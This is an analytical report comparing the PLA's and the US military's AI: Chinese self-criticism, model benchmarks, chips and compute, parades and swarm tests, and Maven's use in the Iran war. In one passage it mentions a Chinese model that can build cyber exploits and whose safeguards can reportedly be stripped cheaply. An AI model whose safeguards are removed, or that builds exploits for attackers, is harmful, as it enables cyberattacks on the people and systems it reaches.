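Wang and colleagues studied publications from January 2024 to July 2025. They began with a few journals and added others as they found them, for a total of 16. They also searched *PLA Daily* and Chinese state television by keyword. For some articles, they could read only abstracts or summaries because the full text was not online.

Chinese military writers wrote mainly about how the PLA hopes to use AI in logistics and in "kill chains", the steps from finding a target to attacking it. Two from an air defense brigade, for example, described a system that works like a taxi app. Commanders would issue a list of targets, and software would assign each to whichever aircraft, ship or missile unit was best placed to strike it.

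The problems described in these publications included a shortage of real-world data, algorithms that couldn't yet manage without it, and officers' limited understanding of AI. *PLA Daily* compared new equipment to a violin, which is only as good as its player. The PLA already uses the phrase "five incapables" for officers who struggle with tasks such as judging a situation or making their own decisions, and Wang and colleagues expect AI to add to the difficulty.

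The last group consisted of weaknesses that AI itself might create. Language models can invent facts. Commanders could end up in an "information cocoon", seeing only what the software showed them. Two professors at a PLA engineering university worried that an enemy might attack the computing centers or power plants that AI depends on.

Wang and colleagues found many reports of PLA units using AI for logistics and training. In the PLA publications they reviewed, faster targeting decisions and cooperating drones appeared only as concepts, with no concrete applications or results. Secrecy could explain this difference, because any military would rather publicize its logistics than its targeting systems, so the lack of reports doesn't show that the PLA has no AI in its weapons. The research literature, by contrast, contained far more studies on weapons than on logistics.

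### Comparing the studies

| Study | What the researchers used | Period | Chinese view of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | Interviews, speeches and reports | Mainly 2017–2018 | Civilian AI close to the US level, armed forces behind |
| Bresnick | 59 journal articles about obstacles | 2020–2022 | Most authors put the US ahead in military AI |
| Takagi | About 370 *PLA Daily* articles | 2023 | No ranking |
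| Wang and colleagues | More than 100 journal and media items | January 2024–July 2025 | No ranking |

Of these studies, only Bresnick's supports the claim that Chinese experts consider the PLA behind in military AI. Nearly all the articles he collected appeared before the US chip controls of October 2022, and his collection ends a month after the release of ChatGPT. Takagi's study and the one by Wang and colleagues use newer texts but don't report whether the Chinese writers held the same view, so Chinese opinion could have changed without these studies showing it.

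Recent self-criticism of the PLA as a whole is still severe. Blasko and Gunnell write that senior leaders expect decades of work before they consider it a modern, world-class military. Geopolitical Futures' *China's Military Self-Critique* reports that *PLA Daily* criticized "profound deficiencies" in how the services operate together. Such deficiencies would hamper AI that passes targets from one service to another, but neither source ranks the PLA's AI.

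Chinese military writers complain most consistently about data. The complaint appears in the journals Bresnick reviewed, in *PLA Daily* in 2023, and in publications from 2024 and 2025. The writers ranged from naval academics to newspaper theorists, and they are unlikely to have all had the same motive for inventing it.

Other complaints seem to have changed, but often because the researchers were looking for different things. Worries about AI inventing facts are probably new, since they spread with language models. Complaints about officers' poor understanding of AI look new only because Bresnick left workforce problems out of his analysis, though the Chinese writers he studied raised them too. Military standards were a major theme in his study and a minor one for Wang and colleagues. The PLA may have improved its standards, or the later researchers may have paid them less attention.

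The biggest disagreement is about the risk that AI could start or widen a war. Most of the scholars Bresnick cites thought new technologies could damage strategic stability, while Wang and colleagues found little discussion of escalation. This is partly because Bresnick searched for "deterrence" and "strategic stability", while many of the later articles came from engineering journals. An engineer improving a missile's guidance has little reason to discuss nuclear crises. But this can't be the whole explanation, because Takagi found warnings about escalation in *PLA Daily*, which Wang and colleagues also searched. Wang and colleagues suggest that PLA writers may save the subject for classified journals, leave it to civilians, or not be very interested in it.

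### What admissions of weakness can show

A specific complaint is good evidence that a problem existed and that somebody in China knew about it, but much weaker evidence of where the PLA stands relative to the United States. Bresnick notes that the US military appears to face many of the same difficulties, including untrustworthy AI, poorly managed data and vulnerable networks. American officials and auditors complain about these at length and in public, whereas Chinese censors can remove complaints and Chinese authors may decide not to write them. Simply comparing the number of complaints could therefore make the PLA appear to have fewer problems than the US military.

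An accurate complaint can also give a false idea of how the PLA would fight. Erickson, introducing Blasko's *Ten Reasons Why China Will Have Trouble Fighting a Modern War* (2015), called the problems significant but added that the PLA also had strengths and "workarounds". Some of the writers Bresnick studied proposed making up for poor sensors by using a great many of them. If the PLA did this, an article about the low quality of Chinese sensors could be entirely correct and still lead an American captain to underestimate the chance of being found.

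Chinese military writers' complaints are more useful for predicting what the PLA will try to fix than for judging what it has now. Rising Powers Initiative, summarizing a 2015 RAND study, notes that the PLA's self-assessments can indicate its priorities for modernization. This seems to have held for undersea detection. The Chinese writers Bresnick studied called underwater sensors inadequate in 2020–2022, and in 2023 and 2024 the PLA published many requests for AI to detect submarines. Those earlier complaints may not accurately describe the PLA's current sensors.

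Research papers are similarly ambiguous. Wang and colleagues take the many studies on communication between unmanned systems as a sign that the PLA has not solved the problem. That is plausible, but engineers also publish improvements to things that already work, so a large body of research can indicate a weakness, heavy investment, or both.

Blasko and Gunnell recommend comparing what the PLA writes about itself with what it does, and with what it could do but avoids. For AI, Wang and colleagues suggest watching the PLA's exercises and its use of new unmanned systems, which are among its best ways to collect the data it lacks. If PLA units began to rely on AI in large, unscripted exercises against an opponent free to deceive them, PLA writers' complaints about a lack of data would begin to seem out of date. The complaints would be more believable if units kept to rehearsed demonstrations.

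## National strength in models, chips and research

Public evidence about the PLA's own AI is scarce, but there is plenty about China's. Companies release models that anyone can test, analysts estimate how much computing power each country has, and databases count papers and patents. Many writers therefore judge the PLA by the country behind it. Set out in full, their inference has four parts:

1. China is strong in AI.
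2. The Chinese state can direct that strength to the PLA.
3. The PLA can absorb it, by fielding the technology widely and learning to use it.
4. Therefore the PLA is strong in AI.

The West Point study of March 2026 reasoned similarly about the United States, inferring a military lead partly from data centers. The premises are easy to overlook in both cases. An analyst who is 90 percent sure of Chinese strength in AI, and 60 percent sure of each of direction and absorption, should be only about 32 percent sure of all three. The PLA could still be strong, since state arms companies develop AI in their own laboratories, but national strength would not be a good reason to think so.

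### How far Chinese models trail

Analysts usually judge Chinese strength by comparing the best Chinese and American language models on benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks. Bloomberg Intelligence, a research firm, put the Chinese shortfall at 6 percent in June 2026, down from 9 percent in May and an average of 10 to 15 percent over the previous year, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, put it at around 3 percent. The Pentagon's finding that the gap narrowed during 2024 fits this trend.

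Rankings can also move quickly against China, because the gap measured in any single month depends partly on who released a model last. ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026) reports that Kimi K3, from the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI, ranked third in the world in July on an index run by the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis. By mid-September it had fallen to ninth because Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI had released newer models. Bloomberg's record low in June likewise came in the month that Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, released GLM-5.2.

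Other analysts measure the gap in months, by working out how long ago an American model first reached the best Chinese model's score. This works better on a scale that combines many tests, such as Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*. *Two Loops* (Luong 2026), a paper for the USCC, used a version built from 39 benchmarks and found the top American models slightly ahead by most measures. The outlook for China had worsened by late November, when Ahmed (2026) reported in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models could end up as much as nine months behind. Ahmed cited US export controls, China's still-maturing chips and a crackdown on distillation.

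Distillation means training one model on the answers of another. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on China concluded in November that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models in this way. They cite federal investigations that found Chinese developers using proxy networks and fraudulent accounts to collect those models' answers. If the committees are right, some of China's strength could fade once American companies block the collection. A copied capability would be as useful to the PLA as an original one, but copying alone is unlikely to put China ahead.

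The committees also argue that China can no longer be assumed to be six months behind in cybersecurity. In September an American developer reported that Zhipu's newest model could build complete cyber exploits on its own, about as well as Mythos Preview, an American model that was considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. Five months is close to six, so this is weak evidence that the lag has shrunk. Access has changed more, because anyone can download Zhipu's model, and the committees estimate that removing its safeguards costs a few thousand dollars of computing.

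Comparing only the best models also ignores the size of the industry. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, contrasts three leading American companies with a changing group of dozens in China. This range of suppliers could help the PLA, because if the US sanctioned one, many others would remain. The example of Zhipu, which has been on a US export blacklist since January 2025, suggests that sanctions may not stop even the targeted supplier.

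### Compute and chips

The American lead is much larger in compute, the processing power needed to train and run AI. The first two rows below come from Luong, and the third comes from Stanford University's AI Index, as reported in American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips*.

| Measure | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Calculations used to train the top model of 2025, on public data | 5 × 10²⁶ (xAI's Grok 4) | 1.5 × 10²⁵ (Alibaba's Qwen3-Max) |
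| Capital spending on AI by major technology companies, 2025 | At least $350 billion | Less than $40 billion |
| Share of world AI computing capacity, by chip company, late 2025 | 96% | A small share, held by Huawei |

Grok 4 took about 33 times as many calculations to train as Qwen3-Max, a far bigger difference than any in benchmark scores. Chinese developers have partly made up for the shortage with efficient designs, such as models that activate only the parts they need for each word. The spending figures are less certain. Luong notes that Bank of America put Chinese spending at $98 billion, more than twice the figure in the table. The 96 percent figure is easy to misread because it is based on which company sells each chip, so an Nvidia chip in a Beijing data center counts as American capacity even if a Chinese company uses it.

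The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's November 2026 report called China's compute gap with the United States "substantial" and attributed it largely to US export controls, according to *US commission says China’s military is seeking Nvidia’s most advanced chips* (Stan, 2026). The commission found that China still trails in advanced chipmaking, memory, chipmaking tools and CUDA, the Nvidia software that many AI developers depend on. Chips from Huawei and Cambricon, the main Chinese alternatives, lag behind those of Nvidia and AMD.

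The commission also found that the PLA was trying to get the restricted American chips. 吳's Taiwanese account of the findings, *算力缺口「相當大」！美國會年度報告* (2026), lists cybersecurity, nuclear simulation and AI development among the intended uses. AsiaOne's *Military-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show* (2026) reports that a university with deep ties to the PLA bought the chips in October. According to 吳, Northwestern Polytechnical University, which has also won an AI contract from the PLA, recently bought the same chip. Reuters found more than $3 billion of Chinese computing projects that used restricted Nvidia chips, according to AsiaOne's *China seeks advanced Nvidia chips for AI weapons despite US curbs* (2026). Chinese companies have also used Nvidia chips remotely in countries such as Malaysia, a loophole that the US Commerce Department moved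 to close in the week of the commission's report.

This is good evidence that Chinese military researchers prefer American chips for some work and that some chips get past the export controls. It is much weaker evidence that the PLA is short of compute, because an army may need only a small part of what a country has. The day after the commission reported, a House committee published records of US licenses to export 879,868 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese companies, out of 3.4 million that exporters had applied to send. Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026) adds that it was unclear how many had arrived, and Nvidia said that week that it had stopped shipping its licensed chips. But even one percent of the approved number would be nearly 8,800 chips, and DeepSeek reported training its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 older ones.

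The national shortage would matter more if the PLA wanted to run large models for thousands of users at once. James (2026), in *China drafts $295 billion plan to build national AI data center grid*, reports that China has drafted a $295 billion plan for a network of AI data centers in which 80 percent of the chips would be Chinese. The network is projected for 2028, but James warns that China may not be able to make enough chips by then.

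### Papers, patents and data

China does best on counts of research papers. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute's Critical Technology Tracker calculates each country's share of the most-cited tenth of papers in each field over five years. In its December 2025 update, China came first in 66 of 74 technologies and the United States in the other eight.

The institute presents highly cited papers as an early sign of what a country may later be able to build, which is reasonable, but they are a poor measure of what the country has already built. The leading American AI companies now publish less of their best work, which lowers the American count without making their models any worse, and armed forces publish even less than the companies do.

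Some of this research can reach the PLA. Dohmen (2025), testifying to the USCC, described the Chinese Academy of Sciences as the world leader among research institutions in highly cited science and engineering papers. The academy oversees 115 institutes and employs more than 60,000 researchers. It also won more AI-related contracts than any other supplier in CSET's collection of PLA award notices, which is stronger evidence of a military benefit than its citations are.

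Patents are less informative. Stanford's AI Index for 2025 credited China with about 70 percent of the AI patents granted worldwide in 2023. But an applicant can patent a drone swarm without building a working one, and Chinese local governments subsidized applications for years, so many patents may have little technical or commercial value.

Data may be a more lasting Chinese advantage. USCC's *How China Is Turning Data into Capital* (2026) argues that developers have largely exhausted the open web, so the scarce data now come from businesses, daily operations and the physical world. Chinese data exchanges, accounting rules and industrial programs target such data. Luong describes a "physical loop" in which robots and factories that use AI produce data used to improve it. Export controls on advanced chips do little to interrupt this loop.

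The commission's annual report has a chapter on how China turns data into "assets and ammunition". The data's military value depends on the task. Records from Chinese factories might help the PLA predict when a truck engine will fail or teach a robot to move crates, but they are unlikely to help a missile distinguish an American destroyer from a decoy. Chinese military writers complain that they lack combat data of that kind.

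### Can the state direct it to the PLA?

China's policy of military-civil fusion is meant to bring civilian technology to the PLA. In 2020 the US State Department described it as an effort to eliminate the barriers between China's civilian and military sectors. Chinese law supports this view, since it obliges companies to help with intelligence and national security work. A company would have little chance of refusing a direct order.

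Elsa Kania and Lorand Laskai argued in a 2021 study for the Center for a New American Security that American policymakers often confused the ambition of China's military-civil fusion policy with its results. China adopted the policy because civilian companies found it so hard to work with the PLA, and many of the barriers remained. Procurement records from 2023 and 2024 partly support both views, since hundreds of newer companies won contracts but state-owned firms took most of the known money.

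The Chinese state can order a developer to hand over a model to the PLA, but it is harder to make talented engineers spend two years enthusiastically adapting that model to secret data that many of them may not be allowed to see. State support also varies by technology. MERICS's *China’s drive toward self-reliance in artificial intelligence* finds that Beijing supports chips most heavily and leaves the development of Chinese software frameworks to large technology companies.

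The dispute matters less for language models that the PLA can download for free. The US military can download them too, so they give neither side a lasting advantage. The PLA would gain more from Chinese companies' engineers and private data, but outsiders know much less about its access to those.

The mixing of civilian and military work also affects how Americans judge the threat, whether or not any technology reaches the PLA. In a security dilemma, steps one country takes for its own safety make another feel less safe. Kot (2025), in *Dual-Use Security Dilemma and the U.S.-China AI Technology Race*, a master's thesis at Oxford, argues that this dilemma worsens when foreigners can't tell civilian from military uses of a technology. Telling them apart is hard partly because the same chip can serve a hospital or a missile designer. It is harder still if private companies are subordinate to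 the state, or if civilian and military industries are closely connected.

Kot traces US export policy since the 1990s, when Washington generally approved sales of technology for civilian use in China and refused those that would directly and significantly help its military. As China's civilian and military industries became harder to separate, and Xi's policies connected them further, US officials struggled more to maintain this distinction. They moved toward restrictions on the whole country, including the chip controls of October 2022. Kot acknowledges that a single case can't show whether the theory holds elsewhere, and that no simple scale measures how closely a country's civilian and military industries are connected.

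If American officials restrict Chinese companies partly because they can't rule out military use, a restriction is not independent proof that the PLA uses a company's AI. Recent chip licenses show how confused the distinction between civilian and military companies has become. The Commerce Department approved 150,000 chips for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba. Both companies are on the Pentagon's 2026 list of alleged Chinese military companies, as are two other approved buyers, Baidu and BYD. The Pentagon added some buyers to the list only after they had received their licenses. CNA's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department issued the licenses within six months.

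### Jeffrey Ding on spreading a technology

Even with full cooperation from Chinese companies, the PLA would have to get AI into thousands of units and teach people to use it. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues that spreading a technology matters more than inventing it first. His 2024 book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* examines technologies with many uses, such as machine tools, electricity and computers. In the late nineteenth century Germany led in chemistry, but the United States grew more powerful by spreading machine-based manufacturing across many industries, which it could do because it trained many ordinary mechanical engineers. Ding expects AI to follow the same pattern and has found that China ranks much lower at spreading technology than at inventing it.

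In *Engines of Power*, Ding and Allan Dafoe extended the argument to armed forces. Electricity changed war gradually, through many separate uses, and the armies that benefited relied on a broad civilian industry. On this view, a small lead in language models should matter less than having enough technicians to connect AI to old radios, radars and supply systems.

Faster fielding could outweigh China's lag in models. Suppose, for illustration, that Chinese models are six months behind American ones, and that the PLA takes a year to get a new model to its units while the US military takes two. PLA units would then be using the equivalent of an 18-month-old American model, while American units would be using a 24-month-old one. The real delays are unknown for both militaries, which is a serious gap in the evidence.

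Some analysts accept that diffusion matters but think China may be good at it. Chan (2026), in testimony to the House Select Committee on China, said that Chinese policymakers want AI as a powerful tool and are not aiming for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people in every area. China's "AI+ Initiative" of August 2025 set targets for using AI in industry, science and public services. Low prices should also help diffusion. Luong reports that in January 2026 Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 matched OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on one index at a quarter of the price. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* warns Americans against fixating on the factors behind their current lead and overlooking how China will use its own strengths.

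These objections to Ding's ranking of China are fair, especially since some of his evidence predates the cheap Chinese models, but they are less convincing when applied to the PLA. A factory manager who buys a poor system loses money and has a reason to replace it, while the PLA's false reporting and centralized command could keep poor systems in use. But the US military is also slow to spread new techniques, so the PLA would not necessarily fall behind.

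Another objection is that AI may not spread the way electricity did. To use electricity, an army had to string wires and buy motors, but it can quickly copy software onto computers it already has. If AI also speeds up AI research, a country with a small lead could widen it before its rival catches up. Diffusion took decades in Ding's historical cases, but a war over Taiwan might last weeks. An advantage that diffusion would eventually erase could still decide that war if the leader had already fielded it.

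### When a small gap matters

For many military tasks, a few months' difference between the best language models should matter very little. Software that recognizes ships in satellite images is usually a small, specialized program whose accuracy depends on its training images, the satellite's sensor and the weather. A general language model that is 3 percent better at law exams and computer code doesn't help if clouds block the satellite's view. For other tasks, such as translating intercepted messages or summarizing maintenance reports, further improvement has less value once a model is reliable, and price and security may matter more.

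Small differences in accuracy matter more on long tasks, because errors accumulate. Suppose one AI agent gets each step right 99 percent of the time and another 98 percent. Few users would notice the difference on a single step. But on a job of 100 steps in which any mistake is fatal, the better agent would succeed about 37 percent of the time and the other about 13 percent. Real agents can sometimes catch and correct their mistakes, which would change both figures. Still, a one-point gap on a benchmark of short questions can mean a large gap in the ability to plan an air campaign or break into a network.

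Compute can matter even when two models are equally good. A force that can run 10,000 copies of an agent can search far more software for weaknesses than a force that can run 500. The gap in chips may therefore affect cyber operations more than the gap in models does, though it would barely affect a drone that carries its own small processor.

Timing matters most in cyber operations. If American defenders use a better model to find and fix a flaw before Chinese attackers discover it, a lead of a few weeks could be enough. If they take six months to install the fix, the attackers could get in with a model that is five months behind.

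## Weapons on display, exercises and use in war

Parades, exercises and wars involve real weapons and soldiers, so they should reveal more about military AI than benchmark scores and chip counts do. How much they reveal depends largely on who controls the conditions. A military staging its own event can choose calm weather and a cooperative target and leave out failed attempts, while an enemy in wartime will make conditions as difficult as possible. The table below ranks the evidence on this basis, from weakest to strongest.

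| Evidence | Who sets the conditions | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| Parade | The military on display | The equipment exists and leaders want people to see it |
| Demonstration on state television | The military and its broadcaster | The system worked at least once, as filmed |
| Exercise | Mostly the military itself, sometimes with foreign ships and aircraft watching | Units have used the system together and, if the exercise had no script, how they cope with surprises |
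| Combat | Both sides | How the system performs against that enemy |

Most public sightings of Chinese military AI come from parades and official media, whereas there is recent evidence from combat about American systems. The American systems are therefore easier to judge, though not necessarily better.

### Uncrewed weapons at the September 2025 parade

The Decoder reports that China's military parade in September 2025 focused less on tanks and marching troops than on uncrewed ground vehicles, underwater and aerial drones, and autonomous combat aircraft meant to fly alongside piloted jets. The parade also included "robot wolves", which are armed and reinforced robotic dogs.

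Announcers on the state broadcast said that the drones used AI. Speaking to Euronews, Bresnick questioned what that meant. The drones might choose their own targets, decide to attack a person, or find their own way to a place. The last would be unremarkable, because many commercial drones can already fly themselves to a set of coordinates. A parade can't show which of these things the drones can do, because they don't have to do any of them in front of the crowd.

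The parade is better evidence of China's manufacturing than of its AI. O'Donnell, also interviewed by Euronews, said the display suggests that China can easily produce hundreds of such drones, and added that showing swarms looks impressive but carries little risk of failure. Lawfare points out that militaries from Saudi Arabia to North Korea hold parades to show off their weapons, encourage patriotic pride and warn potential enemies. A parade can serve these purposes even if the AI is poor.

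The state-owned China South Industries Group, which makes the robot wolves, told Chinese state media that it was working on ways to combine wolf packs with aerial swarms, according to Inbox.lv's *China Trains AI to Control Weapons*, a repost of a Wall Street Journal article. If so, the wolves and drones on parade probably couldn't yet fight together.

### One soldier and 200 drones

In January 2026 a PLA institution used AI in a test of drone swarms. Military Times reports that Chinese state television showed one soldier supervising some 200 drones at once. That number is impressive compared with the PLA's earlier procurement request for a system to control more than 80 aircraft.

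If supervising the 200 drones meant making just one decision for each of them every ten minutes, the soldier would have to make a decision every three seconds. So either the drones did nearly everything themselves, or their task was so simple that they rarely needed a decision. One operator can also run a light show with hundreds of drones, because each follows a preprogrammed route. It is unknown how much the drones in the test decided for themselves, whether anyone jammed their radio links or moved their targets, and how many earlier attempts had failed.

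State television showed another swarm system, Atlas, on March 25. It consists of a ground combat vehicle, a command vehicle and a support vehicle, and the broadcast was the first to show the whole process of using it. Liang (2026), in *Drone swarm tech valued by both defense and civilian sectors*, an article for the state newspaper Global Times, mentions Atlas while reporting a more useful source, an assessment of Chinese swarms by a research institute of the military electronics company CETC. The institute warned that people are easily impressed by hundreds of drones flying together, and that looking impressive is not the same as being effective in combat. It proposed five tests:

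| Test | What CETC says Chinese swarms can do | What it says is still difficult |
|---|---|---|
| Survival | Recover from lost drones, broken communications and interference | Keeping a mix of different vehicles working when an enemy blocks their links |
| Awareness | Pool sensor data to find and locate camouflaged targets | Spotting small targets against a cluttered background |
| Planning | Change formation, choose routes and divide up tasks | Finding new tactics against an opponent who adapts |
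| Carrying out a mission | Scout, strike and assess the damage | Coordinating air, ground and sea vehicles from several services |
| Learning | Improve through training and accumulated experience | Learning entirely on their own while in use |

CETC's list of achievements is partly advertising. The difficulties it reports are more believable, although it also wants research on coordination and jamming to have priority and would probably receive some of the money. It complained about overlapping projects and hype taking precedence over results, which it would have little reason to mention if everything were going well. By CETC's account, China is good at flying large groups of identical drones but less good at getting aircraft, boats and ground vehicles to work together under jamming, as a war over Taiwan would require.

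### The frigate *Qinzhou*

The AI algorithm for the *Qinzhou*, a guided-missile frigate, is meant to cover blind spots in its air defenses. An official website announced the algorithm on March 30, 2026, citing a state media report and experts, who called the ship a "major leap in integrated combat capability" and placed it among the most advanced frigates in service.

The announcement is vague about what the algorithm does. A blind spot could be an arc that the ship's own structure hides from a radar, or the band just above the sea where a low-flying missile is hard to distinguish from reflections off the waves. Software could help with both by combining what several sensors detect, or by recognizing a faint pattern that a human operator would miss. It could not detect a missile that no sensor had picked up.

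This case is better evidence of fielding than the parade or the swarm test because it concerns a named warship. But outsiders don't know whether the algorithm has ever tracked a real missile, how many other ships will get it, or how often it raises a false alarm. False alarms could matter a great deal, since a frigate carries a limited number of missiles and could waste them on false targets such as birds.

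### What analysts said in April 2026

Military Times asked analysts about the PLA's AI a week after the *Qinzhou* announcement, in an article that its sister publication Defense News also carried. The article quoted only a handful of people, who mostly saw China as behind overall.

Yi, the Tsinghua researcher, described China's official attitude to military AI as cautious. She said Chinese academics frankly admit in open publications that China can't close the overall gap for now. Davis, the Australian analyst, was more concerned about where the PLA is heading. He thought AI could let it observe, decide and act faster than a force that relied on people alone. He saw no reason why the PLA wouldn't learn from the American and Israeli use of AI in Iran and build something similar.

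One Taiwan-based analyst thought China may have passed the United States in AI for drone swarms. This doesn't contradict the other analysts' judgments, since a military can trail overall and still lead in one field. The claim is plausible given China's capacity to make drones and its apparent enthusiasm for testing them in large numbers. Confirming it would require comparing Chinese and American swarms on the same task, preferably with an opponent jamming both. Television footage of 200 Chinese drones covers only the Chinese side of that comparison.

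### Maven and the war with Iran

The best evidence of American military AI in use comes from the war with Iran, which the United States and Israel began on February 28, 2026. The US military has reportedly relied on the Maven Smart System, a software platform from Palantir. In Iran, the system collected and combined information on enemy positions from radar signals, satellite and drone images, electronic communications and other sources, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. RTÉ reports that the system includes Claude, a language model made by the American company Anthropic.

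Choosing a target is one part of planning an air strike. Defense One (2026) describes several of the steps. A "weaponeer" matches targets with the available munitions, and a lawyer explains to the commander the consequences of various strikes. Planners turn the resulting database into a war plan, and operations staff use it to write orders for the units that will fly. Maven speeds up at least some of this work. Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads US Central Command, said that AI tools can do in seconds some work that used to take hours or even days, and that people would always decide what to shoot and when.

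CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* reports that Maven helped the United States strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the campaign, ten times what was possible before the system existed. After three weeks the pace settled at 300 to 500 targets a day, according to CSIS figures cited by Al-Monitor (2026). The White House counted more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, an average of about 340 a day, which is consistent with the CSIS figures.

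It is harder to work out how much of this was due to AI. The number of targets a military can strike also depends on its aircraft, bombs and tankers, and planners could have prepared much of the first day's list weeks in advance. DefenseScoop reports that Cooper didn't identify the systems his command used, and that both the Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on Maven's performance. Al-Monitor's assumption that Maven played a central role is reasonable but unconfirmed.

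CSET recounts an older result from the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps, where a team of 20 using Maven did targeting work that had required 2,000 people in 2003. This was a demonstration, so it ranks below the war as evidence. But Maven has since spread to the headquarters of US commands around the world, which have apparently used it under pressure for weeks. No comparable public evidence exists for any Chinese decision support system.

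### Errors and quarrels on the American side

A fast targeting system can also produce mistakes quickly. During the war, a US strike accidentally hit a girls' school. Defense One took this as a sign that Maven had let targeting move faster than people could check it. That may be right, but outdated information or human error could also have caused the strike, as they have caused similar ones in wars without AI. The White House said that every target was a legitimate military target, while The New York Times and other news organizations reported the destruction of civilian facilities. Critics blamed overreliance on AI for targeting errors and unnecessary civilian deaths.

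*Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, from the London defense think tank RUSI, is concerned more with habit than with any single strike. As AI tools become a normal part of military work, officers may give up human consideration for speed. A count of targets struck would not reveal this problem and could even make it look like success.

A dispute with Anthropic has also troubled the US military's adoption of AI. Before the strikes began, the Pentagon and Anthropic were in tense talks over how the military could use the company's model, Claude. The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, and Anthropic sued the department and other federal agencies. The US military was reportedly using Claude in the war during the court case. The PLA is less likely to have this problem, since a Chinese company would find it very hard to refuse the state.

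Maven spread gradually. Several years passed between the XVIII Airborne Corps demonstration and the war with Iran, even though the demonstration had suggested that the system could save an enormous amount of staff. Its use in combat shows that the United States can eventually get an AI system into wide use, but not that it can do so quickly.

### What "Peace Disease" found

China fought its last major war against Vietnam in 1979 and performed relatively poorly. According to 吳 (2026), in *美智庫細數中國6大軟肋 CSIS：解放軍「和平病」削弱實戰能力*, Chinese analysts and Xi call the corrosive effect of the long peace since then "peace disease", and *PLA Daily* has used the phrase repeatedly since 2018. The phrase is also the title of the CSIS report that Jones, Heginbotham and Byman published in November 2026.

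Jones and colleagues think that most studies of the PLA dwell on its strengths, so they studied its weaknesses to provide some balance. They used written sources and interviews with foreign military operators, most of whom did not want to be named. Unlike most analysts, these operators have dealt with the PLA directly, but only in peacetime, and they serve forces that might one day fight it. A pilot who has flown close to Chinese fighters can judge how well they fly, but not how well the software works in a Chinese command post.

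Jones and colleagues are doubtful about the PLA's command, partly because a unit's commander and its political commissar could disagree or cause confusion in combat. Purges have also removed many operational commanders, and it is unclear whether their replacements fight as well. They are more balanced on joint operations, in which several services fight together. The PLA has created standing joint commands that should help, but it also has to change its habits and culture, which takes longer.

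Ma (2026), in *China's military suffers from 'peace disease' despite massive spending on weapons*, quotes some of the report's findings on training. One Chinese scholar complained of too little "smell of gunpowder", and Chinese studies have dismissed heavily scripted pilot training as "nanny-style". A single mistake can end an officer's career. The air force is far better at hitting stationary targets than moving ones, and it last shot down a crewed aircraft in 1967.

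Jones and colleagues mention AI as one of the technologies on which China is spending heavily, but the main weaknesses they identify concern people, organization and equipment. Several of these would still affect AI. If a decision support system recommended an attack within 20 seconds, but the commander and commissar then argued about it for ten minutes, the software would have saved almost no time. An officer who fears making mistakes might follow the software because it provides an excuse if things go wrong, or ignore it because nobody was ever punished for doing things the old way.

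Some kinds of AI would be less affected than systems that pass targets between services. The *Qinzhou*'s algorithm, for example, works inside one ship, whose crew can train with it every week.

### Tirk's case against the skeptics

*Peace Disease* is part of a long debate over whether the PLA is ready to fight. Timothy Heath of RAND argued in 2025 that the PLA was focused on keeping the Communist Party in power rather than on preparing for war. Tirk (2026) answered Heath and other skeptics in *The PLA Is Intended to Fight and Win Wars*, published in April, seven months before the CSIS report. Eli Tirk is a researcher at the China Aerospace Studies Institute, part of the US Air Force's Air University.

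Tirk's evidence on training comes largely from features visible from above. Zhurihe, the PLA's main army training center, has copies of Taiwan's presidential office building and foreign ministry. Another site has what appear to be landing ramps for amphibious vehicles, followed by obstacles, mock road junctions and a village with trenches and multistory buildings. Tirk also argues that the PLA uses its encounters with foreign forces as practice, under the slogan "use the enemy to train the troops". He thinks even a scripted exercise near Taiwan gives commanders experience of complex joint operations.

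Tirk thinks skeptics misunderstand the commissars too. They often cite a figure suggesting that the PLA splits its training 60/40 between military tasks and political indoctrination, but the original source for that figure was about new recruits. Submarine commissars must meet the same military qualifications as other officers, and army company commanders frequently swap roles with their political counterparts in exercises. This should make commanders and commissars less likely to misunderstand each other, although it doesn't show how they would behave if they disagreed in combat.

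Tirk and Jones and colleagues disagree less than the titles of their work suggest. Tirk expects the purges to hurt the top leadership and its ability to run large joint operations, but to cause little disruption to ordinary fighting units. He doubts that even Xi believes the PLA will meet all its requirements for 2027. He mostly shows that the PLA intends to fight and is spending heavily on practice, which does not establish how well it would fight, the subject of the CSIS report.

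Tirk describes what the PLA's goals require of AI, such as software that can process large amounts of data, but offers little evidence of how well such software performs. He does cite a 2024 exercise in Tanzania in which the PLA's new Information Support Force set up networks linking command posts to a headquarters in China, the kind of connection that AI for commanders depends on. He also notes that an air force brigade opposite Taiwan has for several years operated old fighters converted to fly without pilots. These aircraft are in service rather than parade exhibits, but an old jet following a planned route needs little AI.

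Shugart (2026), in *The Risks of Downplaying China's Military*, argues that being unsure whether China would succeed in an invasion is different from being confident that it would fail, a distinction that applies to both sides. He thinks skeptics give too much weight to real Chinese shortcomings and too little to how the PLA gets around them. For example, the Chinese navy has too few landing ships, but it has practised launching amphibious vehicles from civilian ferries. The same caution applies to AI, since some Chinese writers have proposed making up for poor sensors by using large numbers of them.

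### How much combat experience should count

Experience of war should count heavily in judging whether people can use AI under pressure. In war, officers learn which recommendations to distrust, how long a check takes, and what to do when two sources disagree. The United States has had the chance to learn this in Iran, though not without harm, and the PLA has not.

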